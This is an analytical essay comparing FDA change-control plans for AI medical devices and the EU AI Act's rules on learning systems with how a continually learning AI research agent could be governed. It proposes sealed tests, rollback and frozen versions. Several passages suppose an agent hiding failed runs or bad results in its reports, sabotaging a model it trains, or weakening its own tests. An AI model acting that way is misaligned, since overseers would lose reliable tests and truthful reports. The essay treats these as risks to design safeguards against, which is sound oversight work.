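One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model passes the plan's tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking FDA. But if the model can also predict an emergency before it starts, the manufacturer would need a new authorization to offer that feature, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

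The guidance is not binding, but selling a device that departs from its authorized plan is generally illegal. FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### One device through one update

Fibresolve helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from more than 200 other lung conditions. The FDA authorized it in 2024, together with a change plan. The first version used only CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares that version with a second one, which adds another model and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The research team includes the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

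Under the plan, the manufacturer had to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1, both at catching the disease and at ruling it out. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 caught 37 of the 83, three more than version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217 patients, three fewer than version 1. Version 2 passed even though these differences were too small to distinguish from chance, because the plan did not require it to be better than version 1.

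That standard is reasonable for one update, but small losses could add up over a long series of updates, so FDA's comparison with the original version matters.

Version 1 is also still used as a fallback when a patient's lung capacity is unknown, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. The comparison appeared about two years after the authorization. A research agent that learned daily would have been updated about 700 times by then.

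Patryk Dabek and colleagues found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Of these plans, 72% reported all the elements the researchers looked for, including an impact assessment. The researchers called the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify its cause. Their figures do not show how often manufacturers have updated devices under these plans.

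### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Before anyone uses a high-risk system, the AI Act requires its developer to assess whether it complies with the Act. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Such a modification can be a change of purpose or, according to Recital 128, a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Under *Article 43.4* (reproduced by myctrl.tools), a change is not a substantial modification if the developer determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This is close to FDA's approach, but the oversight is weaker. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, so a company can write and approve its own plan.

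Article 15(4) of the Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. For example, a hiring system might favor graduates of a few universities, then learn from the resulting hires that such graduates are the best candidates. A research agent could have the same problem if it learned from reports by earlier versions of itself. If those reports left out failed runs, it would learn to leave them out too.

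No company has to follow these provisions yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days before then. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The date for systems built into products is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The European exception for planned learning therefore has less of a track record than even FDA's 43 plans.

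### Research agents and the Act's exemptions

Even after those dates, the provisions on learning will probably not cover most research agents. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Running training jobs is not one of them, although the provisions could cover an agent that also screened job applicants.

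The Act also exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent built on a model that the company also sells would have trouble meeting the "solely" condition. A model built only for research might qualify, if a court accepted that improving a commercial product is scientific research. The exemption would then mainly cover models that are not sold, which outsiders know least about.

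Another exemption applies to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. It covers the model that a research agent is helping to train, but it may not cover the agent itself, because the Act counts supplying a system for the company's own use as putting it into service. If the agent slipped something harmful into the model, the Act's requirements for the model might not apply until months later.

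These exemptions are useful, since a laboratory that had to assess every experimental model would get little research done. But they mean that a drafter can adopt the Act's rule on planned changes without adopting the Act's scope. How the Act treats agents more generally is also still under discussion. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes adding agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system among its case studies on substantial modification.

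### A change plan for a research agent

Suppose a company has an agent that repairs crashed training jobs and runs small experiments. Each night, the company updates the agent's weights and notes using that day's sessions. Four parts of a device plan would apply fairly well to this case.

| Part of the plan | What it would require | How an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Update limits | Updates may not add tools or permissions, or use the monitor's flags as training data | Compare permissions before and after an update, and inspect the training data |
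| Tests before adoption | The new version must do about as well as the original and the latest version on sealed tasks | Compare the times of tests and releases |
| Rollback | The company must be able to restore approved weights, notes and shared files within an hour | Run an unannounced drill |
| Records | The company must keep each version, its training data and its test results, including failures | Pick a past date and ask the company to restore that day's version |

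The company would need a stricter statistical test than Fibresolve's, though. That test had a 5% chance of passing a version that was exactly ten points worse. If an agent's training produced such a version every night, and each one got a fresh test, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would pass within 30 days. Cutting the chance per test to 0.1% would lower the 30-day chance to 3%.

A ten-point margin would also be far too wide. If the original agent reported its discarded runs correctly in 95% of experiments, a version that did so in 85% would make three times as many false reports. Suppose the margin were two points, and a version two points worse than the original had a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing. The company would then need about 2,300 test experiments a night to give an unchanged agent a 90% chance of passing. If each took half an hour on one chip, as in Anthropic's study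 of alignment failures, the tests would keep 48 chips busy around the clock. A company with a large cluster could easily spare those chips, but it would find it much harder to come up with 2,300 new experiments with known answers every night.

Fibresolve could be checked against diagnoses that doctors had already made, using tissue from surgery for 94.7% of the patients. AI research has no equivalent of a biopsy, and safety researchers often disagreed when they scored proposals for the *TASTE* benchmark. A company can still test some of an agent's work against known answers, by planting faults in code or having the agent repeat an experiment that people have already checked. But an agent that learns from the company's records may have read those answers, so the company would have to keep them away from the agent and replace them regularly. These tests would not show whether the agent had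 become better or worse at choosing which questions to study.

The agent's lack of a narrow purpose makes it harder to decide which changes need a new review. FDA could require one when the alarm software learned to predict emergencies because that was clearly a new use. A research agent, however, is supposed to acquire new abilities. If each one required a review, the company would need reviews constantly, but a plan that allowed "better research" would allow almost anything. A drafter could limit what the agent may access and change, and let it learn new skills within those limits. This would keep the agent from gaining access to model weights, for example, but not from getting better at hiding a bad result in a report it was already allowed to write.

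FDA is looking for a different approach to more general systems. On August 18, FDA (2026) opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI, which it says may bring unique risks. One idea, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, is to assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess trainee doctors. Another is to base FDA's expectations on how serious the medical consequences could be and how independently the device acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of independence that runs from software that only gives information to software that acts entirely on its own.

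These are only ideas for discussion, but the two scales could help define the "levels" of human oversight that IFP asked for but left undefined. An agent drawing graphs for a researcher would need little oversight, while an agent changing a safety test overnight would need a great deal. The comparison with doctors works less well because an agent, unlike a newly qualified doctor, can be copied a thousand times, and all the copies could learn the same bad habit on the same night.

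A device plan also depends on keeping the test separate from what it tests, but a research agent may help write the code for its own tests. Even if it doesn't intend to cheat, an agent that doesn't recognize a certain error would probably not write a test for it. The company should therefore have people and a different model write the tests, store them where the learning agent cannot read them, and let only a named employee change the pass marks. As agents improve, people may need their help to write tests that are hard enough. An older version that no longer learns would be a safer assistant than the agent under test, although it might well overlook the same errors.

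Finally, a manufacturer has a reason to write a change plan, because the plan lets it make the planned changes without a new application for each one. AI companies don't need anyone's permission to update a research agent, so they have no applications to avoid. A specification could create a similar incentive by requiring the full set of monitor tests after every update unless an outside assessor had approved a plan with lighter tests.

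### Freezing the version for high-stakes work

A company could avoid many of these problems by freezing an agent's weights, stored memory and shared files while the agent does certain work. A separate copy could keep learning and take over once it had passed its tests. Medical devices have mostly worked this way. When FDA issued the 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

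Freezing makes the most sense where a mistake would be hard to detect or undo, as in safety tests, changes to monitors and the training of a model intended for release. Test results would then apply to the agent doing the work, and outside testers who needed three weeks could study the same agent throughout. If something went wrong, investigators could run that version again. A clause might read:

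> An agent that can change a safety test, a monitor or the training of a model intended for release must run as a frozen version. The company may replace that version only with one that has passed the full set of tests, and must keep the old version for one year.

An assessor could check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the agent's files at the start and end of the work. The clause depends on what the agent can change, because a company that could decide which work was "high-stakes" would be tempted to give very little work that label.

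The main drawback of freezing an agent is that it falls behind. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European rules, notes that static medical models gradually lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change, but that manufacturers often freeze them anyway because of the cost of reassessment. A company's code changes faster than medicine does, so an agent that could not save notes would keep repeating mistakes that a learning agent had stopped making.

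As a rough estimate, suppose that learning makes an agent 0.5% more productive each day. After 30 days, a frozen version would produce about 14% less than the learning one, and its output over the whole month would be about 7% lower. If a tenth of the company's agent work required frozen versions, the company would lose about 0.7% of its total output. That seems a small loss in exchange for safety tests and monitors that people can rely on. Freezing all the agents would reduce output by about 7%, and companies would have good reason to resist it.

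A frozen version also keeps its faults. If staff found that it misread one kind of error message, they would need a quick way to correct it, such as a short instruction that a named employee approved and the company recorded. They should also be able to return to an earlier approved version without waiting for new tests.

Even a frozen agent's behavior can change during a long task, because everything it reads and writes stays in its context. After a week, it may behave rather differently from the version that passed the tests. The company should therefore start each task from the approved state and limit session length, even though the agent will then spend some time rereading earlier material.
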